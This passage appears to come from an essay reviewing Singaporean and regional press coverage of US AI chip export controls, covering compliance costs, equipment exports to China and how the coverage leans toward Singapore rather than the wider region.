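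Alfred Siew, a former technology correspondent for The Straits Times, had made a blunter argument on the website Techgoondu almost two years earlier. He predicted in *US AI chip controls could force “neutral” countries like Singapore to tighten* (Siew, 2025) that “neutral” countries might have to accept tighter American controls in return for advanced chips. He cited as a precedent G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that removed Chinese equipment from its operations and won approval to sell Microsoft services that used powerful AI chips. Lawrence Wong's offer to facilitate American checks fits the prediction fairly well, although Singapore has not agreed to give up Chinese technology.

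The research institutes focused more on costs. In Fulcrum's *Will Southeast Asian Countries Pass the US’ Heightened Export Controls?*, Maria Monica Wihardja and George Tan warned that the December 2024 controls would raise compliance costs, cut profits and make the region less attractive to chip investors. They noted that Singapore had exported US$6.4 billion of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023, about four times as much as to the US. Tan See Leng assured Parliament that the controls had "limited impact", but he was referring to making and exporting chips and did not address this concern about equipment.

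The Straits Times had covered the same package in *Singapore semiconductor sector could be hit by widening US curbs* (2024), which put the chip industry at about 8% of Singapore's economy and 10% of its manufacturing jobs. Garekar gave the most concrete account of compliance work in the 2026 articles, though she did not estimate its cost. She explained that data centres in Singapore would have to check the direct and indirect ownership of their clients in case they had a Chinese parent company.

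The institutes also wrote more about what governments could do than the paper did in its November reports, which mostly covered what Singapore's government had decided to do. Wihardja and George Tan suggested negotiating exemptions, passing export control laws in countries that lack them, and investing in research to reduce dependence on foreign technology. RSIS described Southeast Asian states as technology "takers" rather than "makers", which had gained investment from the rivalry but were exposed to each new restriction.

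The coverage has a local perspective, but it is more Singaporean than Southeast Asian. Only two of the fifteen articles, Wen's and the July analysis, are mainly about the region as a whole. CNA has also raised the concern about access. In its *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026), experts warned of damage to the region's reputation and AI plans, and CNA also presented the rule as a chance to tighten oversight.

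Fifteen articles are a small part of the paper's output, and The Straits Times probably covers the economic costs more than they suggest. Garekar's December report linked to two stories from the business pages, one on what the blacklisting meant for Megaspeed's operations and another on how the curbs could slow investment and AI adoption across Southeast Asia.
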